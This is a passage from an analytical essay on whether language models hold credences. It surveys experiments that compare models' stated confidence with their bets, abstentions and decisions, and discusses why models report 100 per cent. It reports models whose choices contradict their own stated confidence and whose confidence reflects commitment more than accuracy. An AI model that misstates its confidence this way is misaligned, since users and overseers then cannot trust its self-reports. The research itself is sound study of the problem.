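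These prompts would detect the imaginary model that states half of its credence, if its decisions followed its actual credence. It would accept a bet with a break-even credence of 20 per cent whenever it stated more than 10 per cent, so its decisions wouldn't match its reports. The prompts wouldn't detect a model that made its decisions fit its false reports.

The highest break-even credence in the set is one third, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model that states 99 per cent confidence would accept a bet that requires 99.9. The points are also worthless to the model, as Herrmann and Levinstein would point out, and the model only has to say whether it would *recommend* the bet. Agreement between reports and decisions therefore shows that a model can apply the payoffs it has read about to a fairly stable estimate, but not that it would stake anything of its own.

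Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing them to it and assuming it is rational. On that view, their results are good evidence that the strongest models have degrees of belief. Someone who thinks credences are inner states can find the results less convincing. Any system that responds to age and diabetes should give higher answers to all 16 prompts for an older patient with diabetes, even if it handles each prompt separately. The answers would then vary together because the patients differ, and there might be no single credence behind them.

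### The model or the conversation

A further experiment by Smolin and Wilder partly answers this worry because it holds the case fixed. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times without settling on a number. They then had the model continue from each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability. If only the case mattered, the probabilities should not depend on which piece of reasoning the model continued from.

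About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder could also usually predict a model's decisions better from probabilities reported after the same reasoning than from probabilities reported after other reasoning about the same case. So reports and decisions share something beyond the description of the patient, but this might be only the written reasoning, which the model reads again each time it produces another token.

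The credence could belong to the model, meaning the fixed set of numerical weights produced by training, or to an *instance*, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. Probabilities that followed different reasoning still predicted decisions better than guessing, so instances of a model tend to have similar credences. Their credences can still differ, because two instances that begin with the same evidence can reach different conclusions.

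The distinction affects how we should interpret a mismatch between words and actions. In the earlier example, a model says in one conversation that there is a 60 per cent chance that a folder has a backup, and deletes the folder in another. It may have acted against its own estimate. But the second instance may have reasoned differently and reached 99 per cent, in which case its action fits its credence and the first instance's report would be about a different credence. To find out which happened, we would have to ask the second instance too, and its decision might influence its answer. Researchers who ask for the estimate and the choice separately, to stop one from affecting the other, have to accept some of this uncertainty.

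### Probabilities that don't fit together

If a model had a single stable set of credences, its answers in separate conversations should roughly obey the laws of probability, but they often don't. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, one question per conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 50 per cent to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55 per cent to the winner not being a Democrat. These add up to 105 per cent, which is enough for a Dutch book.

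The same model gave a 60 per cent probability to Russia controlling at least 70 per cent of Donbass, a region of Ukraine, at the end of October 2026. It gave 80 per cent to Russia controlling at least 75 per cent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because Russia can't control 75 per cent of the region without controlling 70. Someone who sold a $1 ticket on the 70 per cent claim for 60 cents and bought one on the 75 per cent claim for 80 cents would lose $1.20 if Russia controlled at least 70 but less than 75 per cent, and 20 cents otherwise.

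Filbry and colleagues tried 30 sets of questions on each model. Some sets paired a claim with its negation, some raised a threshold step by step, and some reworded the same claim. For almost every model and type of question, more than half of the sets produced a violation. When they asked all the questions in a set in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B had only one violation in 30.

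These rates probably make the models look less coherent than they are. The researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and they used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different answers to the same question. But the low rates within one conversation may overstate the models' coherence. A model that can see it has just written "50 per cent" only has to subtract from 100, which it can do without a stable opinion about the election.

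Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how serious the violations are. They asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various stocks and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against each model's stated probabilities could guarantee. This profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's incoherence ten times worse.

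Being dogmatic is an easy way to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who gives probability one to every stock rising by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. So a model that answers 0 or 100 per cent to everything could pass a Dutch book test without having any sensible opinions.

Some newer systems give more consistent probabilities. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about half the difference for Qwen's stated probabilities. But when they asked it separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to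 1 almost perfectly.

Incoherent answers don't prove that a model has no credences, since people's credences break the laws of probability too. A model that acts on the probabilities it states may still be incoherent. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's overall probability of a disease matched the weighted average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, as the laws of probability require. The models that did well on sufficiency and monotonicity didn't necessarily do well on this test.

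Incoherence does make choices harder to predict from reports. Suppose we offer Gemini 2.5 Pro a bet that Russia will control at least 70 per cent of Donbass, with a break-even credence of 0.7. Going by its stated 60 per cent, it should decline. But it gave 80 per cent to the stronger claim, and anyone willing to bet on the stronger claim at these odds should be even more willing to bet on the weaker one. The two reports imply opposite choices, and we can find out which one the model's choice will match only by offering it the bet.

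## Experiments that compare what models say with what they stake

Since late 2025, several research groups have made offers of this kind. Some gave models pretend money to bet on future events or on other models' answers. Others let models skip questions but penalized wrong answers, so that answering became a bet on being right. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments, models bet against their own stated confidence or ignored enormous penalties, but in others their stated confidence predicted their choices well.

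### Betting at a market price

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) took 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They asked seven models how likely each event was. They then gave the models the Metaculus forecast as a market price and asked them to bet some of an imaginary $100.

By a model's own credence, a bet has zero expected profit when that credence equals the market's probability, so the model should bet on the event if its credence is higher and against it if its credence is lower.

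The right amount to bet depends on how much the model values money. Pal and colleagues told the models either to value every dollar equally, in which case they should stake the whole $100, or to value money logarithmically, as Bernoulli proposed. With logarithmic values, the best share of the money to stake on the event is

(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

where *p* is the model's credence and *m* is the market's probability. Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion. With a credence of 0.35 and a market probability of 0.25, the share is 0.1/0.75, so the model should stake about $13.

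As a check, the researchers first offered the models bets on a fair coin in a market where the probability of heads was set at 25 or 75 per cent. Six of the seven models always bet on the right side, and Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed. Most models could therefore do the task when the true probability was obvious.

The models did much worse on the Metaculus questions. On both measures of confidence, every model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. With logarithmic values, most models' bets were further from the best bets, on average, than betting nothing would have been.

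The models saw the market price only when they came to bet, and since the price is evidence about the event, they might reasonably have revised their estimates. But suppose a model states 70 per cent, sees a market at 50 per cent, and settles on a figure in between. Its new estimate is above the market's, so it should still bet on the event, but with less money. Deferring to the market can therefore explain small bets, but not bets on the wrong side.

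A model might also reach a different estimate the second time, since the betting prompt told it to form its own estimate first. If it had stated 52 per cent and the market was at 50, a small change could reverse the bet. But random changes like this shouldn't make a model wrong more than half the time. Each model also mostly chose the same side under both ways of valuing money, which suggests it was following some policy.

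One such policy would be to bet on whichever outcome is more likely, regardless of price. Suppose the market gives an event a 5 per cent chance and a model gives it 15. The model should bet on the event, because the price is below its own estimate, but under this policy it would bet against it. Models that give more cautious probabilities than the market would often make this mistake. The published rates don't show whether the models followed this policy.

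Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without prices. In one, a model could answer a trivia question itself or use a search tool that it knew to be reliable. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the model could keep the answer or change it. No single level of confidence is the right one for searching or backing down, so the researchers only checked whether a model searched less, and kept its answer more often, as its confidence rose. They scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model's choices followed this pattern perfectly.

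Most models did moderately well. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 after a user challenged them. But Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relation to whether it searched.

Good calibration didn't make a model's bets consistent with its stated confidence. Across all the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. A model's stated confidence can match how often it is right even when its bets don't follow that confidence.

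### Larger and smaller stakes

A model that chooses how much to bet may reveal its confidence without stating a probability. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds. They started with a million coins and learned their results after each of four rounds.

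| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Of the 170 largest bets, 168 were right. Todasco concludes that the stakes provided a confidence signal that plain yes-or-no predictions lack.

The signal is probably weaker than the table suggests, because the predictors had more coins to bet in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. In the first round they had a million coins for 150 bets, so they could stake at most about 6,700 coins per bet on average. By the last round they had about 4.3 million coins, enough for an average of nearly 29,000. Their accuracy rose from 75 to 87 per cent. Large bets would therefore have been right more often than small ones even if the predictors had staked the same amount on every prediction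 within a round. Comparing bets from the same round would show how much of the pattern remains.

Todasco didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether their stakes matched the probabilities they would have stated. It was also a pilot with only nine betting runs, all on questions with definite answers.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected both probabilities and stakes from four AI assistants. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the assistants searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money at bookmakers' odds. All four had the same favourite in 92 per cent of matches, but they bet very differently.

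| Assistant | Correlation between confidence and stake | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.85 | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | +3.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.53 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.20 | −18.1% |

Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident. This can be consistent with its stated confidence, because a good bet depends on the payout as well as the probability of winning. Suppose a model gives an outsider a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a $10 bet would return $40. The expected return is $12, so the bet is worth taking. If the model gives the favourite a 70 per cent chance and a $10 bet would return $14, the expected return is only $9.80, so the model should bet on the outsider even though it expects the favourite to win.

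Claude seems to have been looking for bets like the one on the outsider. It mentioned the betting market in every forecast, yet 58 per cent of its bets were against the market's favourite, and those bets lost 24 per cent of the money staked. Its probabilities for the outsiders may have been too high. To find out whether Claude acted on its stated confidence, we would have to compare each stake with the gap between its probability and the market's, because the correlation with confidence alone isn't enough to show this.

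The same caution applies to Grok. Its stakes closely followed its confidence, but their correlation with its estimated advantage over the market was only 0.13. A bettor who staked more on likelier winners, whatever the odds, would produce this pattern. Grok did well, but favourites in the tournament won slightly more often than the odds implied, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would also have made about 10 per cent.

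The assistants also gave their probabilities and bets in the same reply, so they could have adjusted one to fit the other. With only one tournament, the differences in returns could easily be due to luck.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a simpler bet. A model scored 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and scored nothing if it abstained. The break-even credence for answering is therefore λ/(1 + λ). If the penalty is 1 point, the model should answer when it is at least 50 per cent sure. If the penalty is 10, it should be at least about 91 per cent sure, and if it is 100, about 99 per cent.

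The researchers gave ten models questions from three tests, with penalties of up to 100 points, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The hardest test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models mostly got wrong.

The models hardly ever abstained, whether the penalty for a mistake was a fraction of a point or 100 points. Their answers and stated confidence also stayed roughly the same. Their confidence shouldn't change with the penalty, since the penalty is no evidence about whether an answer is right.

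Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had applied the break-even rule to its own stated confidence. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. They divided each score by 1 + λ so that scores could be compared across penalties, which means a model that answered every question wrong would score close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score under the break-even rule |
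|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

Both models would have gained a great deal by acting on their stated confidence. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence in its answers averaged only about 50 per cent, but it kept answering even when doing so called for more than 90 per cent confidence.

These gains don't show that the confidence figures were reliable. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero, which is better than either score under the rule. When most answers are wrong and mistakes are heavily penalized, almost any rule that makes a model answer less often will raise its score. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because the model was right much more often than its stated confidence implied.

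The wording of the prompt may also have discouraged abstaining. It explained the scoring but told the model to "provide your best answer", which a model could take as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues tried another version that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

Models responded more to penalties in other experiments. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work with multiple-choice questions in which leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, though their choices didn't maximise their expected score. They chose better when the researchers asked only for the decision, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

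*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a study at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also seems to disagree with Wang and colleagues. Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task and to decide whether to take it on when failure was costly. Every model was overconfident, but the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates.

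Suppose a model thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a job, and the break-even credence is 70 per cent. It should accept the job. If its real chance is only 50 per cent, it will lose on average because its estimate was wrong, even though it acted on that estimate. Someone who saw only the losses couldn't tell this model from one of Wang and colleagues' models. Better estimates would help this model, but not one that doesn't act on its estimates.

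### Standing by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated answering a question from deciding whether to send the answer. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about a second stage. Later, the researcher showed it the question and its answer and, without stating any penalty, let it either send the answer to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know".

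To measure how well stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer, we can pair an answer it stood by with one it withdrew and check whether it stated more confidence in the first. Guessing would be right half the time. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one measures how well confidence predicts correctness. Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence put the pairs in the right order 16 percentage points more often, on average, for the decision to stand by an answer than for correctness.

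Token probabilities had no such advantage. In the four models that answered without reasoning at length first, they predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness. They were also better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. (For the models that did reason first, the token probabilities are harder to interpret, because much of the uncertainty may already have gone into the reasoning.)

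Part of this result could be automatic. If a model stands by an answer whenever its stated confidence is above 70 per cent, that confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. But it can't predict correctness perfectly unless every answer above 70 per cent is right and every answer below it is wrong. So even if the model were honestly estimating correctness, its stated confidence would predict its decisions better than it predicted correctness.

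Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing from stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could explain. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision, typically putting 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50 per cent. It didn't predict correctness, with 49 per cent of pairs in the right order. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

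The same pattern could come from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of chemistry. It will state high confidence in wrong chemistry answers and also stand by them, so its stated confidence will predict its decisions without predicting whether its answers are correct. Similarly, a person's credences usually predict their bets better than they predict the outcomes. Kumaran's finding is bad news for users who treat stated confidence as a measure of accuracy, but we should expect it if models act on their stated confidence.

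Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before it was told that it could withdraw the answer. A probe could distinguish an answer the model would keep from one it would withdraw in 94 per cent of pairs, and a right answer from a wrong one in 66 per cent. The activations formed two fairly distinct groups, and the smaller group contained about 16 per cent of the answers, close to the 15 per cent that the model later withdrew. The model may therefore have already classified each answer as good enough to give or not.

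In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and four colleagues estimated this dividing line for GPT-4o. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. They measured its confidence by its token probabilities, adjusted to match how often it was right. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent. The change was gradual, so it sometimes answered below that level and abstained above it.

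The researchers changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to weaken or strengthen its confidence signal. It abstained from 66.5 per cent of questions when they weakened the signal the most, and from 7 per cent when they strengthened it the most. These changes mostly worked by making the model's answers more or less probable relative to abstaining, and had a smaller effect on how much confidence it required to answer.

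Models seem to differ in how much confidence they require before answering a question. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know ...* describes a game in which models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most were more likely to keep the questions they could answer, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many. The same general pattern appeared when models had no teammate and could skip questions instead.

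### Does each model have a fixed cut-off?

These results would be consistent if each model had a fixed cut-off, a level of internal confidence above which it answers regardless of the stakes. Suppose a model's cut-off is 60 per cent. It would answer when 70 per cent sure and abstain when 50 per cent sure, so its confidence would predict its choices, as Kumaran found. But it would make the same choices whether the penalty for a mistake was 1 point or 100, as Wang and colleagues found.

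Training could produce such a cut-off. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

points from answering, which is more than zero when *p* is above 0.5. Training with these rewards therefore favours a cut-off of 50 per cent. If wrong answers cost nothing, as on many ordinary tests, the best cut-off is zero and the model should always guess. A model that had learned to do this might go on guessing when a prompt announced a penalty. But this is only a possible origin, since we don't know which rewards shaped most of the models in these experiments.

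GPT-4o's confidence cut-off for answering changes with instructions, so it isn't strictly fixed. In the causal study, Kumaran and colleagues told the model to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. The model abstained more as the percentage rose, whereas with a strictly fixed cut-off the instruction should have had no effect.

GPT-4o didn't follow the instruction very precisely, though. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 per cent, but according to the statistical model that the researchers fitted to its choices, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46 per cent. Gemma 3 barely responded to the same prompt, so the researchers tested 20 rewordings, most of which worked much better, and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest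 threshold.

Another test is to change the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *A* points instead of nothing, answering is worth it only when

*p* ≥ (*L* + *A*)/(*W* + *L*)

*I-CALM* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with GPT-5 mini. In the basic version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 70 per cent sure. Raising the penalty to 100 points lifts that threshold to about 99.4 per cent, and raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points means that abstaining always scores more than answering. Either change should therefore have made the model abstain from nearly everything, but its choices were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty.

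This is hard to explain if the model used a fixed cut-off, and equally hard if it calculated expected values. Perhaps a large reward for abstaining suggests to the model that it should abstain, while under a large penalty it still tries to find the right answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes other work consistent with this explanation. In one experiment, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

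A single number also can't describe the same model in every setting. Kumaran's models withdrew their answers less often under a more neutral prompt, although their stated confidence still predicted whether they withdrew an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models abstained so rarely that any cut-off must have been below nearly all of their confidence levels. Results like that can't distinguish a model with a very low cut-off from one that doesn't use its confidence.

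A better description is that models have a default cut-off for answering, and that instructions and wording can move it but a numerical penalty often doesn't. To respond to a penalty of 10 points, a model has to work out that it needs to be about 91 per cent sure, estimate how sure it is, and compare the two. An instruction to answer only when more than 91 per cent sure removes the first step. This would explain why GPT-4o responded to explicit thresholds, and why models chose better when researchers split the task into steps.

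It may also explain why the models in Barkan and colleagues' study did better. Those models had to decide whether to attempt a task, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' study had to decide and answer in one go, and they had mostly learned to answer questions. We could test this by giving the same model the same questions and penalties in both formats.

Training a model to adjust its cut-off has proved difficult. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* mentions a model whose decisions remained insensitive to the threshold in its prompt even after reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices. In another experiment, one model that saw the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

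The default cut-off can't explain why Pal and colleagues' models bet on the wrong side, because those models couldn't abstain. But ignoring the price of a bet is similar to ignoring the penalty for a mistake. In both cases, the model may have a reasonable idea of what is likely but fail to combine it with the payoffs.

### Older and newer models

Much of the evidence for a gap between what models say and what they do comes from models that their developers have since replaced. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and small open models from 2024. The estimated 77 per cent cut-off is for GPT-4o too. Wang and colleagues used models from 2025, including the smaller versions of GPT-5 but not the full model. Even the assistants that bet on the World Cup in the summer of 2026 were no longer their companies' best by the end of the year.

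Stronger models may be better at matching their actions to their stated confidence. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the right thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the sort of adjustment GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano failed to make. Yamin and colleagues had also found that stronger models' actions usually revealed little beyond their stated probabilities.

The comparison is indirect because GPT-5.6 Terra wasn't judging its own answers and never needed a probability above a third to act, whereas Wang and colleagues' models failed when they needed to be more than 90 per cent sure. A model could make the first kind of decision well and still answer too readily in the second, especially if it states nearly the same high confidence in everything.

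## What it means when a model reports 100 per cent

Some models state nearly the same confidence in everything, often 100. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, without reasoning first. It then rated its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 100 defined in the prompt as "totally certain". It gave a usable number for 296 answers, and 292 of those numbers were 100.

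About 40 per cent of the 296 answers were wrong. At most four of the wrong answers can have had a rating below 100, so at least 39 per cent of the answers that the model rated at 100 were wrong.

Small models often report very high confidence too. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven models trained to follow instructions. On average, 91.7 per cent of a model's confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50, but the models got only 59 to 76 per cent of the questions right. Cacioli grouped all ratings of 95 or higher together, so we can't tell how many were exactly 100.

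Larger models can have the same problem on particular tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99.35 per cent on a set of true-or-false questions. At that level of confidence, it should have been wrong on about one question in 150, but it was wrong on about one in seven.

### The newest models

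More recent models don't always report high confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular place or object. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and tended to give its right answers higher ratings than its wrong ones. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ratings were either close to 25, which the prompt described as a random guess, or between 80 and 100.

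A model's confidence also depends on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, three times each. When the collection contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. The same model was much less confident in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models had to match pieces of writing to their authors' ages. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the Ultra version choose 100 open mathematical conjectures it thought it could probably settle. Its confidence was moderate but still far too high.

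| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Authors' ages | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | About 92% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Authors' ages | 67% | 94% |

The success rates on the financial documents are probably a little too low, because Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording. The conjectures are also an unusual test, because a model that picks the problems it is most confident about will tend to pick ones where its confidence is too high.

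GPT-5.6 Sol gave ratings close to 100 for one kind of question and in the sixties for another, so it does not rate every answer near the top of the scale. Its 98.5 per cent on the documents was too high, but it probably reflects something about how the model assessed those answers.

### An output that is certain to occur

It is tempting to think that a model which always writes "100" must be certain of something. To see why this doesn't follow, we need to look at how a model chooses its next token. It first computes a score for every token it could write. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

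probability of a token = *e*^(its score) / (the sum of *e*^(score) over all tokens)

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to any finite power gives a result above zero, so every token has a probability above zero and no token has a probability of exactly one. (A computer may round a tiny probability to zero.) This resembles regularity, but it applies to pieces of text rather than to ways the world might be.

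Suppose a model is about to state its confidence, and for simplicity that each number is a single token and only three have scores worth considering:

| Token | Score | *e*^(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 95 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the program draws tokens according to these probabilities, the model will write "100" about 60 per cent of the time. But many researchers use greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, in which the program always picks the most probable token. The model will then write "100" every time. Both Kumaran and Cacioli used greedy decoding for the ratings described above.

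An output can be certain to occur even though the model assigns it a probability of only 0.6. So a model that always answers "Yes" needn't have credence one that the answer is yes.

The 0.6 is the probability that the model writes "100", which isn't its credence in the answer either. A model could be very likely to write "100" about an answer that it would readily give up.

Even the probability a model assigns to its answer can be misleadingly close to one. To make Gemma 4's token probabilities on MMLU-Pro match how often it was right, Kumaran had to divide its scores by 4.5 before applying the softmax. If there were only two possible answers, this would reduce a probability of 0.999 to about 0.82.

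### Four ways to arrive at 100

A model might report 100 per cent because it rounds. On questions about how long a person would live, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1 per cent for models that reason at length. Fewer than 1 per cent of the token probabilities they checked were multiples of 5. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 will report any credence above 0.975 as 100. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, which many prompts require, it will still report any credence above 0.995 as 100.

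Rounding a high credence up to 1 only slightly worsens a model's score on most calibration tests. The Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues used, is a proper scoring rule that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a credence of 0.98 that reports 1 adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to its expected penalty. But if it bets as though its credence were 1, it could accept a bet that wins 1 point or loses 999. At a credence of 0.98, it would lose 19 points on average.

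Rounding can't turn 60 per cent into 100, though, so it doesn't explain Gemma 4's ratings unless the model was also badly overconfident. Another possibility is that the model has just learned to write "100" after "Confidence:". Good evidence supports this. Gemma 4's numbers were almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, putting only 50 per cent of right-wrong pairs in the correct order. When Kumaran had it choose from a list of phrases between "No chance" and "Almost certain", the figure rose to 64 per cent. Its adjusted token probabilities ordered 80 per cent of pairs correctly, so the model had information about its mistakes that its numbers didn't reflect.

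Cacioli found a similar gap in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). The model gave 97.7 per cent of its answers a confidence rating at or near the top, but only 57.2 per cent were right. A probe of its activations ranked up to 84 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 55 per cent for its ratings. Cacioli then trained the model on examples in which the stated confidence depended on how many of its ten attempts at the question were correct. After training, it rated almost every answer either 5 or 95, and only about half received top ratings. It was right on 22 per cent of the answers it rated 5 and 77 per cent of those it rated 95.

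This result needs to be replicated, because it came from a later modification to Cacioli's original training plan, which had failed. The model also answered fewer trivia questions correctly afterwards. Still, it is hard to see why the ratings would change so much if the original ones had been careful estimates.

Some of the habit may come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares models from three families before and after this training, and reports that it made them more confident without making them correspondingly more accurate. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that small models doing arithmetic gave confidence ratings at both ends of the scale, not just the top, with about the same error rate at each.

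A third explanation is that the model has a high credence and uses "100 per cent" loosely, as people do. Someone who says "I'm a hundred per cent sure I locked the door" may have a credence of 0.99 and go back to check the lock after a burglary next door. The prompts may encourage this. Kumaran's prompt describes 70 as "moderately confident" and 100 as "totally certain", so a model could pick the number whose description fits best. Unlike a model that rounds, a model that uses the phrase loosely might keep reporting 100 even if it were allowed decimals. It would be better to ask the model how often it would expect to be wrong about answers like this one, since "about once in 200" is hard to confuse with "never".

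Finally, the model may have overlooked a possibility. Sánchez describes the task of working out whether a fund may buy more of an investment. The answer depends on which version of the fund's rules was in force on a given date, and that version may be in a document that doesn't mention the others. A model that never looks for a later version might correctly apply the rules it has found and report 100 per cent. In Weatherson's terms, its decision table has no column for a later version. Michael and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" for relevant knowledge that a system lacks without being aware of it.

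The report of 100 seems close to what Greco means by credence one only in this last case. Asking again is also least likely to help here, because the model will go through the same possibilities and get the same answer. If we ask whether the rules might have changed, its confidence may fall, but the question also gives it a hint. Even if a report of 100 expressed credence one exactly, it wouldn't show that the model had missed a possibility. Nora had credence one that the coin would land tails, though she had an endless run of heads in mind the whole time.

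### Two answers at 100 per cent

Bets can help us tell these cases apart. Suppose a model says it is 100 per cent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and also 100 per cent sure that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. In separate conversations, we offer it three bets on each answer. Every bet wins 1 point if the answer is right, but the possible loss is 9, 99 or 999 points. The model might respond like this:

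| Possible loss | Break-even credence | Canberra | Agincourt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0.9 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 99 points | 0.99 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 999 points | 0.999 | Accepts | Refuses |

If the model bets to maximise its expected points, its credence about Agincourt is between 0.9 and 0.99. Its credence about Canberra is at least 0.999, and might be one. If it had first refused at 999 points, its credence would be between 0.99 and 0.999. If it had refused all three bets, its credence would be no higher than 0.9, and its report of 100 would be seriously misleading.

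These bounds hold only if the model takes the losses into account, and many models don't. A model that accepts every bet because it ignores the losses would appear to have a credence of at least 0.999 in everything. We can check for this with a bet whose probability we know, such as a bet that a fair 500-sided die won't land on 1. The probability is 0.998, so the model should accept at a loss of 99 and refuse at a loss of 999. If it accepts both, we learn very little from its willingness to bet on Canberra. If it refuses both, it may just avoid large losses, and its refusal to bet on Agincourt is weak evidence too.

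We should also offer each bet several times and sample the model's answers instead of using greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model that is 51 per cent likely to accept will accept every time, so we won't be able to distinguish a close decision from an easy one.

### How far the evidence goes

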